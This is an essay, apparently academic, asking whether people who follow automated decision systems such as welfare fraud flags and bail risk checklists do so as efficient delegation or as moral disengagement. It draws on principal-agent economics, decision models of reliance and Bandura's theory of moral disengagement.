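# Why People Follow Automated Decision Systems: Efficient Delegation or Moral Disengagement

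## What it means to defer to an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case, or recommends one to a person who decides. Welfare offices use such systems to pick out suspicious claims, lenders to screen applicants, and American courts to advise judges on bail. In most of these places a person may still reject what the software recommends. People often follow it anyway, sometimes against their own view of the case. One explanation is that the software is accurate enough and that checking it takes more effort than it is worth. Another is that following it lets people feel, or appear, less responsible for what happens.

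Efficient delegation is hard to tell apart from moral disengagement. In an invented example, a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim for help with rent. The software has compared the claimant's bank records with the income on the form, and the screen shows a fraud flag, an estimated 70 percent probability of fraud and the words "suspend payment". The caseworker has four minutes before the next file. The flagged deposits look like a relative paying back a loan, a pattern this caseworker has seen in honest claims. Checking would take a phone call and a request for documents. The caseworker clicks "confirm", and the payment stops.

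The office's log stores the claim number, the flag, the time and the click, which fit two explanations of why the caseworker clicked. The caseworker may have sensibly relied on the software because it has processed far more accounts than any caseworker, and nobody can chase every doubt in four minutes. A worse explanation is that the caseworker suspected an honest person was about to lose the rent money, and clicked because the flag made the suspension the computer's doing, or would at least make it look that way to a supervisor.

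### The terms

Official definitions of an automated decision system are broad. The definition in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" (quoted in Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail). The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* tells departments to ask whether the software assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought. Under that test, a program that estimates the probability of fraud or recommends approving or denying a benefit qualifies, but one that only enforces a legal age limit does not. The system can use any technique, however simple. The bail tool in Albright's study was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions.

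A prediction is an estimate of what is true or will happen, and a recommendation names an action. On the caseworker's screen, "70 percent" is the prediction and "suspend payment" is the recommendation, and somebody had to decide that 70 percent is high enough to stop a person's money. In Albright's example, Kentucky's checklist gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24. In 2011 the state legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14, which covered 90 percent of cases. Judges had previously granted such release in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 to match the judges' existing practice, which would have changed the recommendation for many defendants without changing their scores.

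In practice, people can treat a prediction as a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* that a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to order a test, even though the software makes no recommendation. A caseworker who saw only "70 percent" beside a red flag would probably also read it as a recommendation.

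Deferring to an automated decision system means adopting its recommendation in place of one's own judgment while free to do otherwise. A caseworker who could reject a fraud flag but accepts it while still doubting it has deferred. If the caseworker finds the flag convincing and comes to believe that the claim is fraudulent, the flag has served as evidence for the caseworker's own judgment. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommender systems, takes up a similar distinction from the philosopher Doyle, who reserves the term "pure deference" for taking a recommendation "at face value" instead of weighing it with the rest of one's evidence.

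The other half concerns freedom, which comes in degrees. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. A Kentucky judge could override by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer on the phone. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), reports that some local managers there discouraged or prohibited overrides. A clerk under such a ban is obeying a manager, and counting that as deference to a machine would be misleading. The invented caseworker has an override button and a box for reasons. Using them takes time and may attract attention, but nobody forbids it.

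Delegation is handing a decision to another person or a machine before knowing what it will choose. If the office let the caseworker tick a box that automatically confirmed every flag above 60 percent, ticking it would be delegation. A person who defers sees the answer first and then approves it under their own name. The difference shrinks if the person has decided in advance to confirm whatever appears. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because it came from an automated system, the process has in effect become automated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same lesson from the European case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, where the score counted as the decision because the lender simply adopted it.

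### Where a person still decides

Albright arranges the possible settings in four steps, from least to most reliant on algorithms. Applied to the benefits office, they look like this:

1. The caseworker has no algorithmic information and reads the file alone.
2. The caseworker sees a prediction, "70 percent", and nothing else from the software.
3. The caseworker sees the prediction and a recommendation, "suspend payment".
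4. A rule based on the algorithm stops the payment, and no caseworker takes part.

The dispute about deference concerns the two middle steps, because deference requires both an algorithm and a caseworker to defer to it. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?*, an article on Albright's research, that the two ends of the range get most of the scrutiny, although the middle is common where the stakes are high. For example, a lender's software may recommend refusing every applicant below some threshold, while an employee makes the final decision. Mental health professionals may see a prediction that a patient will self-harm, then decide for themselves whether to admit the patient to hospital.

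Responsibility is also hardest to assign in the middle steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assigns a different question to each stage of a case. For a prediction, the question is whether it was accurate and fair. For a decision, it is whether the person who followed the advice was really judging or only reacting, and whether that person could in practice have overridden it. The caseworker had an override button, but it is debatable whether four minutes was enough time to make it usable.

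### Two explanations

Efficient delegation is the explanation that people defer because the expected gain from judging for themselves does not justify the time and effort. Much of that time and effort goes into checking the recommendation, which is called the verification cost. Suppose that the phone call and the documents would take the caseworker half an hour, and that flags like this one are right seven times in ten. That half hour is taken from other claimants, and the caseworker may learn nothing from it. Confirming such flags without checking them is then a reasonable policy for someone with too little time. It can be reasonable even for someone who would do better than the machine. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) derives from a simple model that a fully informed person may follow a less accurate system because the "effort to override is not worth the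 marginal gain". Efficient delegation is therefore compatible with overreliance, which means following a recommendation that is wrong. It is also efficient only from the decider's point of view, since the claimant, who bears the loss if the flag is wrong, might value half an hour of checking much more highly.

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the mental steps by which people act against their own moral standards without blaming themselves. The most relevant form here is displacement of responsibility, in which a person holds an authority responsible for the act, in this case the machine or its designers. On this account, the caseworker thinks it wrong to cut off someone who is probably honest, and would be ashamed to do it on a hunch. The flag removes that shame because "the system flagged it" describes what happened but also serves as an excuse, and the caseworker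 can rely on the excuse without noticing.

The caseworker might also feel very guilty and still confirm the flag, because a supervisor will ask fewer questions if they do. This is blame avoidance, which means making a choice to reduce the blame one expects from others. It differs from a drop in felt responsibility, which is the degree to which a person sees the outcome as their own doing. The EDPS describes operators who hesitate to override a system because it may later turn out to have been right. Operators have more to fear from lenient decisions. In lending and bail, as McKay explains, a mistake becomes visible only after the lenient choice, when the borrower defaults or the defendant fails to appear. Nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A benefits office is a little different, since a claimant can appeal, but a fraud that the caseworker let through despite a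 flag would still be easier to trace to them than a wrongly confirmed flag.

Efficient delegation and moral disengagement each cover arguments from several fields. The case for efficient delegation draws on economists who study effort and incentives, decision theorists, and philosophers who ask when a layperson ought to trust an expert. A caseworker who defers because the software knows more differs from one who defers to save time, though both may be choosing sensibly. The case for moral disengagement comes mostly from social psychology, but economists also study blame. McLaughlin and Spiess give the decision-maker in their model an extra loss for mistakes made against the recommendation, and Albright interprets the bail results as a shift of blame from judges to the legislature. Blame avoidance can thus be one more factor in an economist's calculation, and a disagreement over which explanation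 is right can become one over which factors to count. It is more useful to distinguish avoiding the effort of finding out the truth from avoiding responsibility for the decision.

The common phrase "automation bias" describes a behaviour without specifying whether its cause is efficient delegation or moral disengagement. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses it for the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice, just after offering both explanations: people may "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack time, context or skills, and they may follow the computer to minimise their own responsibility.

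Clerks in Polish job centres, a real counterpart to the caseworker, could accept or refuse the profile that the program assigned. They refused just under 1 in 100, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the scheme's abolition. The article gives lack of time as the main reason for so few refusals, and adds that clerks feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Both motives were apparently present in the same offices, and quite possibly in the same clerk.

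### What a high rate of agreement leaves open

A figure like the Polish one looks like strong evidence of something. By itself it does not even establish that people deferred, because it includes every case in which the clerk would have reached the same answer alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, accordingly define reliance only over disagreements. It is the probability that a person chooses the machine's answer, given that the machine's answer differs from the person's own:

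reliance = P(final choice = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ own answer)

Two caseworkers with identical logs, each showing 950 of 1,000 flags confirmed, can differ in how much they rely on the system. Suppose the first would have reached the same conclusion on 900 of the flags without the system, and gave way on 50 of the other 100, a reliance of 50 percent. The second would have reached the same conclusion on only 500, and gave way on 450 of the other 500, a reliance of 90 percent.

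Telling them apart requires knowing what each would have decided without the flag, which offices seldom ask but researchers can. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured objectively whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and kept 22 of 729 search results. They excluded studies that measured only agreement or switching, because agreeing with a system does not show how its advice influenced the person. Twenty of the 22 used a multi-step procedure, which lets researchers record a person's own answer before the advice appears. Twenty also used novices, so the better measurements come mainly from people unlike an experienced caseworker.

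Agreeing often with an algorithm may also be good judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so most of the judges would have made better decisions by deferring more. This does not show why other people defer, since someone can do the right thing to avoid blame. But it means frequent agreement is not necessarily a fault that needs a psychological explanation.

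Even a perfect measure of reliance would not show why a person relied on the system. The invented caseworker doubted the flag but confirmed it, which counts as reliance under the definition of Guo and colleagues whether the caseworker was saving time or shedding responsibility. Telling these motives apart requires changing the circumstances, by giving the caseworker more time, changing the reward, or changing who will take the blame.

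### Why the cause matters

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes human oversight as a centrepiece of efforts around the world to regulate government algorithms. If overseers usually confirm the algorithm's decisions, a legislature or an employer will want to change that, and what would work depends on why the overseers confirm them.

If the caseworker is delegating efficiently, the remedy is to make checking easier or accuracy more rewarding. The office could put the suspicious deposits on the same screen as the flag, allow twenty minutes for doubtful claims, or pay for correct decisions. Holstein and colleagues tested similar payments and report less overreliance. If the caseworker is disowning the decision, more time to check may not change it. The remedy then is clearer personal accountability, such as a rule that whoever suspends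 a payment must write the reason and sign the letter to the claimant. For a caseworker who is only short of time, that rule adds paperwork to a job that already leaves too little time to think.

Accountability can also increase deference. If an office requires caseworkers to give written reasons for overriding the system but not for confirming its decisions, they must answer for disagreeing with it, and those anxious about blame will disagree less. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and letting them override without fear of reprisal. Recommending both is sensible for a regulator unsure whether people defer because they lack time or because they fear blame, but the extra review time is expensive for the office.

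Many workplaces encourage both efficient delegation and moral disengagement. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) observes that staff usually keep final responsibility for decisions made with algorithmic support, have no say in whether to use it, and are expected to decide faster with it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a study of Polish job centres, looks beyond the clerk's mental limits to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A change in any of these could affect deference under either explanation. A smaller caseload, for example, gives caseworkers more time to check the system's output and also removes lack of time as an excuse for not checking.

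## The theory of deference as efficient delegation

Economists had a theory of delegation long before anyone applied it to software. The theory describes a principal, who has the right to make a decision, and an agent, who knows more about the matter but may want something different. A standard example is a company's board and its managers. The board can make a decision itself with poor information, or it can let the managers decide and accept that they will bias the decision towards their own aims. Delegating is better for the board when the managers' knowledge improves the decision more than their bias worsens it.

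Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, trace the literature on this problem to the economist Bengt Holmström, whose *On The Theory of Delegation* appeared in 1984. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) model a principal who fixes a set of permitted decisions and an agent who picks its favourite from the set. A benefits office would do this if it let its software cut payments by up to 50 euros a month on its own and kept larger cuts for caseworkers. Alonso and Matouschek show that a simple range like this is best when the two parties' aims are close enough.

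How closely the agent's aims must match the principal's depends on how much the principal knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares handing over a decision with asking the agent for information and then deciding. The principal does better by handing it over unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Someone who knows almost nothing about a case can therefore do better by delegating, even to an agent who is quite biased.

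Software has no aims of its own, but people choose what it predicts and where the cutoff lies, and their aims can differ from those of the person who receives the advice. Kentucky's legislature, for example, chose a far more lenient bail cutoff than judges had followed in practice, so a judge who distrusted the recommendation may have disagreed with the cutoff and not with the checklist behind it.

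### Formal and real authority

A person who defers to an automated decision system keeps the right to decide, unlike someone who delegates outright. The closest economic account of this is *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A boss who can overrule a subordinate has formal authority. But a boss who knows little about the options should sensibly approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because overruling it risks picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority.

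In their model, several projects look identical until someone investigates them, and some are very bad. The principal puts in effort that brings a probability E of learning everything about the projects, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns everything with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. An uninformed one approves the agent's favourite, which on average is worth only a fraction a of B, where a measures how well their aims agree. The benefit to the principal of a little more investigation is then

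(1 − a × e) × B

If the agent is always informed (e = 1) and a is 0.9, the principal gains only a tenth of B by finding out for herself. She investigates more when she has more at stake, and less when the agent is well informed and shares her aims or when she has too much else to do. Aghion and Tirole describe an overloaded principal who endorses many poor proposals without wanting to, and they list urgency as another cause. The invented caseworker, with four minutes and an override button, has formal authority over the claim but little real authority.

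Aghion and Tirole assume that even the agent's favourite project is better for the principal than no project, so an uninformed principal approves everything. This assumption fits a benefits office badly, because "no project" there means that the claimant keeps receiving money. A caseworker who considered continued payment a safe default could refuse doubtful flags without investigating them or having better information than the software. The theory explains confirming flags by default only if the caseworker expects refusing them by default to turn out worse.

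In the theory, approving without looking has another benefit, but only when the agent is human. Human subordinates work harder on their proposals if they expect the boss to leave them alone. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisations always operate with some overload, because a busy boss interferes less. A fraud program's accuracy on today's claims does not depend on how often caseworkers overrule it, though the caseworkers' own effort can fall. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study an organisation that chooses whether a person or an AI system should have the final say. The AI system's choices fit the organisation's aims better, but the person will learn about the options only if given a reason to. When the organisation needs that effort, it is more likely to let the person decide, and it invests less in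 making the AI system reliable.

Dessein shows that keeping a veto over a delegated decision usually leaves a principal worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. This may not justify removing an override button, even though the button is a kind of veto. An employee can anticipate a veto and adjust a proposal to get it through, but software that scores claims in a fixed way does not adjust to the caseworker who reads the score. The people who set the software's cutoff might, however.

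A program can also gain real authority in a less obvious way, through the choices it offers. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI systems that propose a menu of options and frame the trade-offs between them, and argues that such a system can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The caseworker's screen offers "suspend payment" but not "ask the claimant about these deposits". A hurried caseworker is less likely to think of the missing option, though it might have been the better choice.

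### When accepting beats judging for oneself

Aghion and Tirole's principal gives way because she knows less. Holstein and colleagues derive a rule, building on an earlier framework by Bansal and colleagues, under which a person may give way while knowing more. The person faces one case and either accepts the machine's answer or works out an answer alone. P_AI is the probability that the machine is right, and P_H the probability that the person would be right working alone. A right answer earns the person a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Working alone also costs effort, λ, whether or not the answer turns out right. The expected payoffs are

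accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

working alone: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

The person should accept if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Both lines contain −β, which cancels. That leaves P_AI × (γ + β) on one side and P_H × (γ + β) − λ on the other, and dividing by γ + β gives

accept if P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is how much better off the decider is being right than being wrong. The fraction λ/(γ + β) is the effort relative to those stakes, and it is how much less accurate than the person the machine can be and still be worth following.

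Suppose that a caseworker would be right 85 percent of the time and the machine is right 80 percent of the time. Let the reward and the penalty each be 1 and the effort 0.2. The threshold is then 0.85 − 0.2/2 = 0.75. The machine's accuracy is above this threshold, so the caseworker should follow it even though it is less accurate. Accepting yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while working alone yields 0.85 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.5. Over a hundred claims, a caseworker who always accepts makes 20 mistakes instead of 15. The five extra mistakes lose 10 units in missed rewards and added penalties, but accepting saves 20 units of effort.

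Higher stakes can reverse the advice. If the reward and the penalty each double to 2, the threshold rises to 0.80 and the caseworker has no reason to prefer either course. If the stakes rise further, working alone is the better choice. A salaried employee whose pay and prospects barely depend on whether a decision was correct might have a γ + β of only 0.2. The threshold is then 0.85 − 1, which is below zero, so under the rule the employee should accept the output even of a machine that is always wrong. The result follows correctly from the employee's incentives, but a job with those incentives is badly designed. Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where effort is high and rewards for accuracy are weak, and name medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation.

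They also derive a correction, which is to pay the person a bonus for each case that he or she works out alone and gets right. A bonus of λ/P_H exactly offsets the effort. In the example, this is 0.2/0.85, or about 0.24. The person then follows the machine only if it is at least as accurate as he or she is.

The rule assumes that people know both probabilities in each case and can trust the machine's stated confidence. The caseworker sees the software's figure of 70 percent on the screen but has no such figure for their own accuracy on claims with odd deposits. The rule also treats λ as fixed, although the value of half an hour depends on who else is waiting. In a quiet week, the same caseworker using the same software might have good reason to pick up the phone.

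### Choosing how much to check

A caseworker can usually check the machine's work rather than accept a flag outright or investigate from scratch. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. The employer, which the paper calls the institution, judges only results. It has more at stake in them than the worker does and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

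Workers differ in two abilities. Execution efficiency, β, makes it cheaper to do the task by hand. Checking skill, α, raises the share of the machine's errors that a given amount of checking catches. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in the acceptance rule.)

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a set of default values. The worker succeeds in 75 percent of tasks by hand and the AI system in 65 percent. A success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure costs 6. For the institution the figures are 14 and 12, and it bears 0.3 of the worker's costs. Doing the task by hand costs the worker 5 × (1 − β). For a worker with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, that cost is 2.5, and the payoffs to the worker are

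by hand: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0

delegating without checking: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

The institution sees it differently:

by hand: 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75

delegating without checking: 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9

This worker does not check because checking would lower the worker's expected payoff. Checking as hard as possible reduces the payoff by 1 and catches only one error in six. Each caught error adds 8 on average, because redoing the task has a 75 percent chance of turning a failure into a success, a gain of 14, but takes effort equivalent to 2.5. Since the AI system errs in 35 percent of tasks, full checking adds an average of 0.35 × 1/6 × 8, or about 0.47, which is less than the 1 it subtracts. Lighter checking also produces a net loss.

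Other workers, with the same default values, fare as follows. The figures in brackets are what working by hand would have brought.

| Efficiency β | Checking skill α | AI accuracy | Best choice for the worker | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 65% | delegate, no checking | 3.10 (2.00) | 4.90 (6.75) |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 65% | delegate and check | 3.55 (2.00) | 7.34 (6.75) |
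| 0.71 | 0.10 | 65% | delegate, no checking | 3.10 (3.05) | 4.90 (7.07) |
| 0.73 | 0.10 | 65% | work by hand | 3.15 | 7.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 65% | work by hand | 3.25 | 7.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.26 | 65% | delegate and check | 3.27 (3.25) | 6.26 (7.13) |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 65% | work by hand | 3.50 | 7.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 70% | delegate, no checking | 3.80 (3.50) | 6.20 (7.20) |

A worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is always everything or nothing. The switch comes at β = 0.72, so of two nearly identical workers with β of 0.71 and 0.73, one delegates every task and the other delegates none. Deference in an office could therefore jump after a minor change in workload or software, and observers might wrongly attribute the jump to a change in attitudes. Huang and colleagues show that the jump softens, and some workers delegate only part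 of their tasks, if the drawbacks of delegation grow faster as workers delegate more. They find the same broad pattern of gains and losses after relaxing several other assumptions.

In two of the table's comparisons, an improvement in the worker's skill or the machine's accuracy leads to worse results. A worker with β = 0.75 whose checking skill rises from 0.24 to 0.26 switches from working by hand to delegating and checking. The switch is very slightly better for the worker but clearly worse for the institution, because the worker now checks well enough to find delegation attractive but still misses most of the errors. When the machine's accuracy rises from 65 to 70 percent, the worker with β = 0.80 stops working by hand, and the task's success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent.

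Huang and colleagues chose the default values to make these effects visible, so the sizes of the gaps mean little. They also try the model on one real case, a clinician reading chest X-rays, from a dataset of 33 clinicians. Working alone, this clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases. The AI system alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the system's output did so in 15. Reading with the system took about a third less time. The model describes this kind of trade between time and accuracy, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the dataset's design, not the clinician, determined when the system's output was available. Given the values that Huang and colleagues infer, the model predicts that this clinician would choose to work alone. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model, and it should not count as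 evidence that clinicians reason this way.

### Machines as epistemic authorities

While economists ask whether deferring is beneficial, philosophers who write on expertise ask what a person ought to believe when someone else is better placed to know. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson can have good reason to believe something because an expert has good reasons for it, even if the layperson could neither gather nor follow those reasons. Most people's belief that their medicine works rests on experts' reasons in this way.

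The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds a more demanding view. As *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes it, an authority's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons rather than be added to them. Philosophers call this preemption, and it is a defence of deference in the strict sense. The main argument for it, which Lange credits to Zagzebski and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is based on track records. If an authority is reliably right more often than you are, you will be right most often by agreeing with it every time, and less often if you compromise between its view and yours.

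Suppose a program classifies 90 of 100 claims correctly, a caseworker working alone classifies 70 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 claims. The program is right on 27 of those and the caseworker on 7, though the caseworker may feel confident in many of the 34. A caseworker who always adopts the program's answer gets 90 claims right, while one who stands firm in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, gets 80 right.

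The weak point is the assumption that the disagreements are "chosen at random", because a caseworker may be able to tell which ones to stand firm on. If she recognises 5 of the 7 claims on which the program has gone wrong, and wrongly overrules it on only 2 of the other 27, she gets 93 right, more than she or the program would alone. This possibility is the main attraction of the rival total evidence view, on which an authority's belief is a weighty reason to be considered along with one's other reasons. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, one of its defenders, has also objected that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities, because someone who has learned to trust a bad authority, and who sets aside all independent reasons when it speaks, has nothing left with which to find the mistake.

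The dispute is partly empirical, because which advice is better depends on whether people can tell their good objections from their bad ones. Preemption is better for those who cannot. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so on that record they would have done well to take Zagzebski's advice.

Accounts of epistemic authority differ on whether software can qualify. Some require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which a fraud program could not do. Others require only that it be in a much better position to supply the truth. Lange adopts a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger, which requires that the authority be far better placed in the subject, that it be able and prepared to help, and that the person correctly believe this. Lange argues that some AI systems already qualify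 in narrow fields such as reading medical images, and he treats their success as a reason to reject the accounts that require beliefs.

Under this definition, whether a machine is an authority depends on the user, and "far better placed" is a demanding standard. The machine in the worked example for the acceptance rule is right less often than the caseworker, so it is not an authority for her, even though following it is worthwhile. A flag that is right seven times in ten might be an authority for a new recruit but not for someone with twenty years of experience with such claims.

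Lange nevertheless rejects preemption for AI systems because he thinks the usual objections to it become stronger. Any authority can miss something the layperson knows, but users of a machine with an impressive record may assume that it has already taken their information into account. An attentive listener can also notice when human experts hesitate, contradict themselves or break the standards of their profession, while many AI systems give no such warnings. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of a colleague's can usually ask for the colleague's reasons, but many systems would give her a diagnosis without any grounds for it. These objections apply less to some systems, such as the Kentucky bail checklist, which any judge could read through.

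In place of preemption, Lange proposes a default with exceptions. A user should defer to a recognised AI authority unless one of these conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

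The invented caseworker meets the last condition, because they recognise the deposits as a likely loan repayment and so have good reason to doubt the flag. Lange's view therefore does not justify confirming it. On a narrow view of self-interest, confirming may still be reasonable under the acceptance rule, because checking would take half an hour and the caseworker has little at stake.

The effort of checking a system also matters in both approaches. Lange admits that his account is demanding in practice. A caseworker may not have time to find out whether a system has a record of bias or has handled a certain kind of claim before. If users must confirm all four points before deferring, some will decide that this isn't worth the effort either.

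### What "rational" means here

In these models, a rational choice is the best one for the decider, given what the decider wants and believes. It need not be the most accurate choice available, as in the earlier example of the caseworker who accepts 20 mistakes instead of 15. Even a choice that is best in every respect will sometimes produce overreliance. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) gives the example of a user who knows that an AI system is right 80 percent of the time, partly right 10 percent and wrong 10 percent. If accepting its answers unchecked is the best option, the user will still accept some wrong ones, despite having no better choice. Biswas counts a partly right answer as half an error and puts the expected overreliance at 0.15.

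Biswas distinguishes overreliance from regret, which is how much worse a choice was than the best one available at the time. The two can move in opposite directions. In Biswas's simulations of people who solve tasks alone, accept an AI system's answers or check them, overreliance was highest, at 0.28, when tasks were hard and the system was poor. Regret was moderate in that case, at 0.17, because people were unlikely to do much better alone. When tasks were hard and the system was good, regret reached 0.44, although overreliance was only 0.12. These users deferred too much to a system that was rarely wrong. An auditor who counted only the wrong recommendations that staff accepted would therefore rank the two situations in the wrong order.

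Deference can also be a rational choice based on a false belief, in which case it only seems efficient to the person deferring. In Biswas's model, a user learns the truth about an answer only by checking it, and answers accepted unchecked leave a vaguer, overly favourable impression. A caseworker who stopped checking flags two years ago, for sound reasons, may not find out that the software has since become worse. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI system delegate more than they should, even by their own standards, and that more of them harm the institution.

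A rational choice also doesn't have to be good for anyone else. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker gains 1.1 by delegating and the institution loses 1.85. Neither figure includes the loss to the person whose rent money stops. Complaints and lost appeals may lead an employer to take some account of claimants, but a claimant who gives up without appealing costs the office nothing and may even improve its savings figures.

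The theory is hard to use as an explanation because its terms are loose. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that effort and a person's own accuracy are hard to observe. If researchers can assume any values for them after the fact, they can make almost any act of deference look efficient, including one motivated by fear or indifference. The reward and the penalty are just as loose, since the penalty for a mistake could include a reprimand, as it does in models that count blame as a penalty. To explain deference by efficiency, researchers have to measure the effort and the stakes independently of the deference itself, or change them and see whether people respond.

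A caseworker who stops an honest person's rent money to save half an hour has made a moral choice. The choice may be rational, in that the half hour was worth more to the caseworker than the risk of error, but that does not settle whether it was acceptable. The office may share the blame, because it decided how many files a caseworker must clear and whether anyone would be rewarded for checking. The acceptance rule does not include how responsible the caseworker feels, so two people with the same accuracy, workload and pay should make the same choice under it, even if one is troubled by the decision and the other attributes it to the computer.

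## The theory of deference as moral disengagement

Albert Bandura's theory addresses the feeling of responsibility, which the acceptance rule leaves out. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) describes how people monitor their own conduct, compare it with their moral standards, and approve of or condemn themselves. This self-judgment mostly works in advance, because people refrain from acts they expect to be ashamed of.

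Moral restraint can fail even when a person's standards stay the same. It works only when something activates it, and people have many ways of keeping it inactive, which Bandura calls moral disengagement. He notes that adolescents who differ in delinquency often hold the same abstract values but differ in how easily they excuse themselves from following them. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, found that young people who disengaged readily expected less guilt over harming others and were more involved in delinquent behaviour. This finding concerns people's general tendency to disengage, so it doesn't show whether a particular tool makes anyone do so.

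Bandura lists eight mechanisms:

- Moral justification: the person sees the act as serving a good cause, as soldiers do who believe they are fighting oppressors.
- Euphemistic labelling: a mild name makes the act sound harmless. One of Bandura's examples is "career alternative enhancement", a government phrase for dismissal.
- Advantageous comparison: the act looks minor beside something worse, such as the crimes of an enemy.
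- Displacement of responsibility: the person treats an authority as the author of the act.
- Diffusion of responsibility: so many people take part that none of them feels answerable.
- Disregard or distortion of consequences: the person avoids learning about the harm, plays it down or disputes the evidence for it.
- Dehumanisation: the person stops seeing the victims as people with feelings and hopes.
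- Attribution of blame: the person decides that the victims, or the circumstances, brought the harm about.

A fraud flag could contribute to any of these mechanisms of moral disengagement. "Suspend payment" is a milder phrase than "leave this tenant without rent money", and the word "fraud" already puts the blame on the claimant. But the machine itself can play a part in only four of them: displacement of responsibility, diffusion of responsibility, disregard of consequences and dehumanisation.

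### What a machine can contribute

According to Bandura, people will do things they normally reject if a legitimate authority accepts responsibility for the effects. Outside the laboratory, authorities seldom accept it openly. They hint at what they want and avoid asking questions whose answers would incriminate them. Their subordinates also keep some sense of responsibility. Bandura distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, and observes that the most effective functionaries have a strong sense of duty but feel no accountability. A caseworker who displaces responsibility could therefore be very conscientious, completing every file fully and on time, while blaming the computer for the hardship that follows.

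Software fits this mechanism imperfectly because it cannot accept responsibility. Either the caseworker must treat it as if it could, or the real authority must be people such as its designers or the managers who bought it.

Bandura describes how dividing up a task can diffuse responsibility even without an authority. Each part looks harmless, so people focus on doing theirs efficiently and stop asking what the whole task is for. He quotes a prison guard who strapped down prisoners' legs at 126 executions and said, "I never pulled the trigger." The work behind a stopped rent payment is divided in a similar way. One team chose the bank records, a contractor built the model, a manager set the cutoff and the caseworker clicked to stop the payment.

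In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, participants acted as supervisors who could punish a group of problem-solvers with electric shocks for poor work. The shocks were fake. Some supervisors chose the intensity alone and others jointly, and they heard the problem-solvers described in humanising, neutral or animal terms. Over ten rounds, supervisors punished more harshly when they chose jointly or heard the problem-solvers described in animal terms, and most harshly when both applied. Those who chose alone and heard the humanising description rejected punishment and rarely made excuses. The experiment is good evidence that shared responsibility weakens restraint, but the supervisors shared it with other people, and sharing it with a computer may not have the same effect.

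Harming people is also easier when their suffering is out of sight. Bandura cites research suggesting that even a strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly if they do not see the harm they cause. If so, making the caseworker sign each suspension letter might achieve little unless the caseworker also learns what happened to the claimant.

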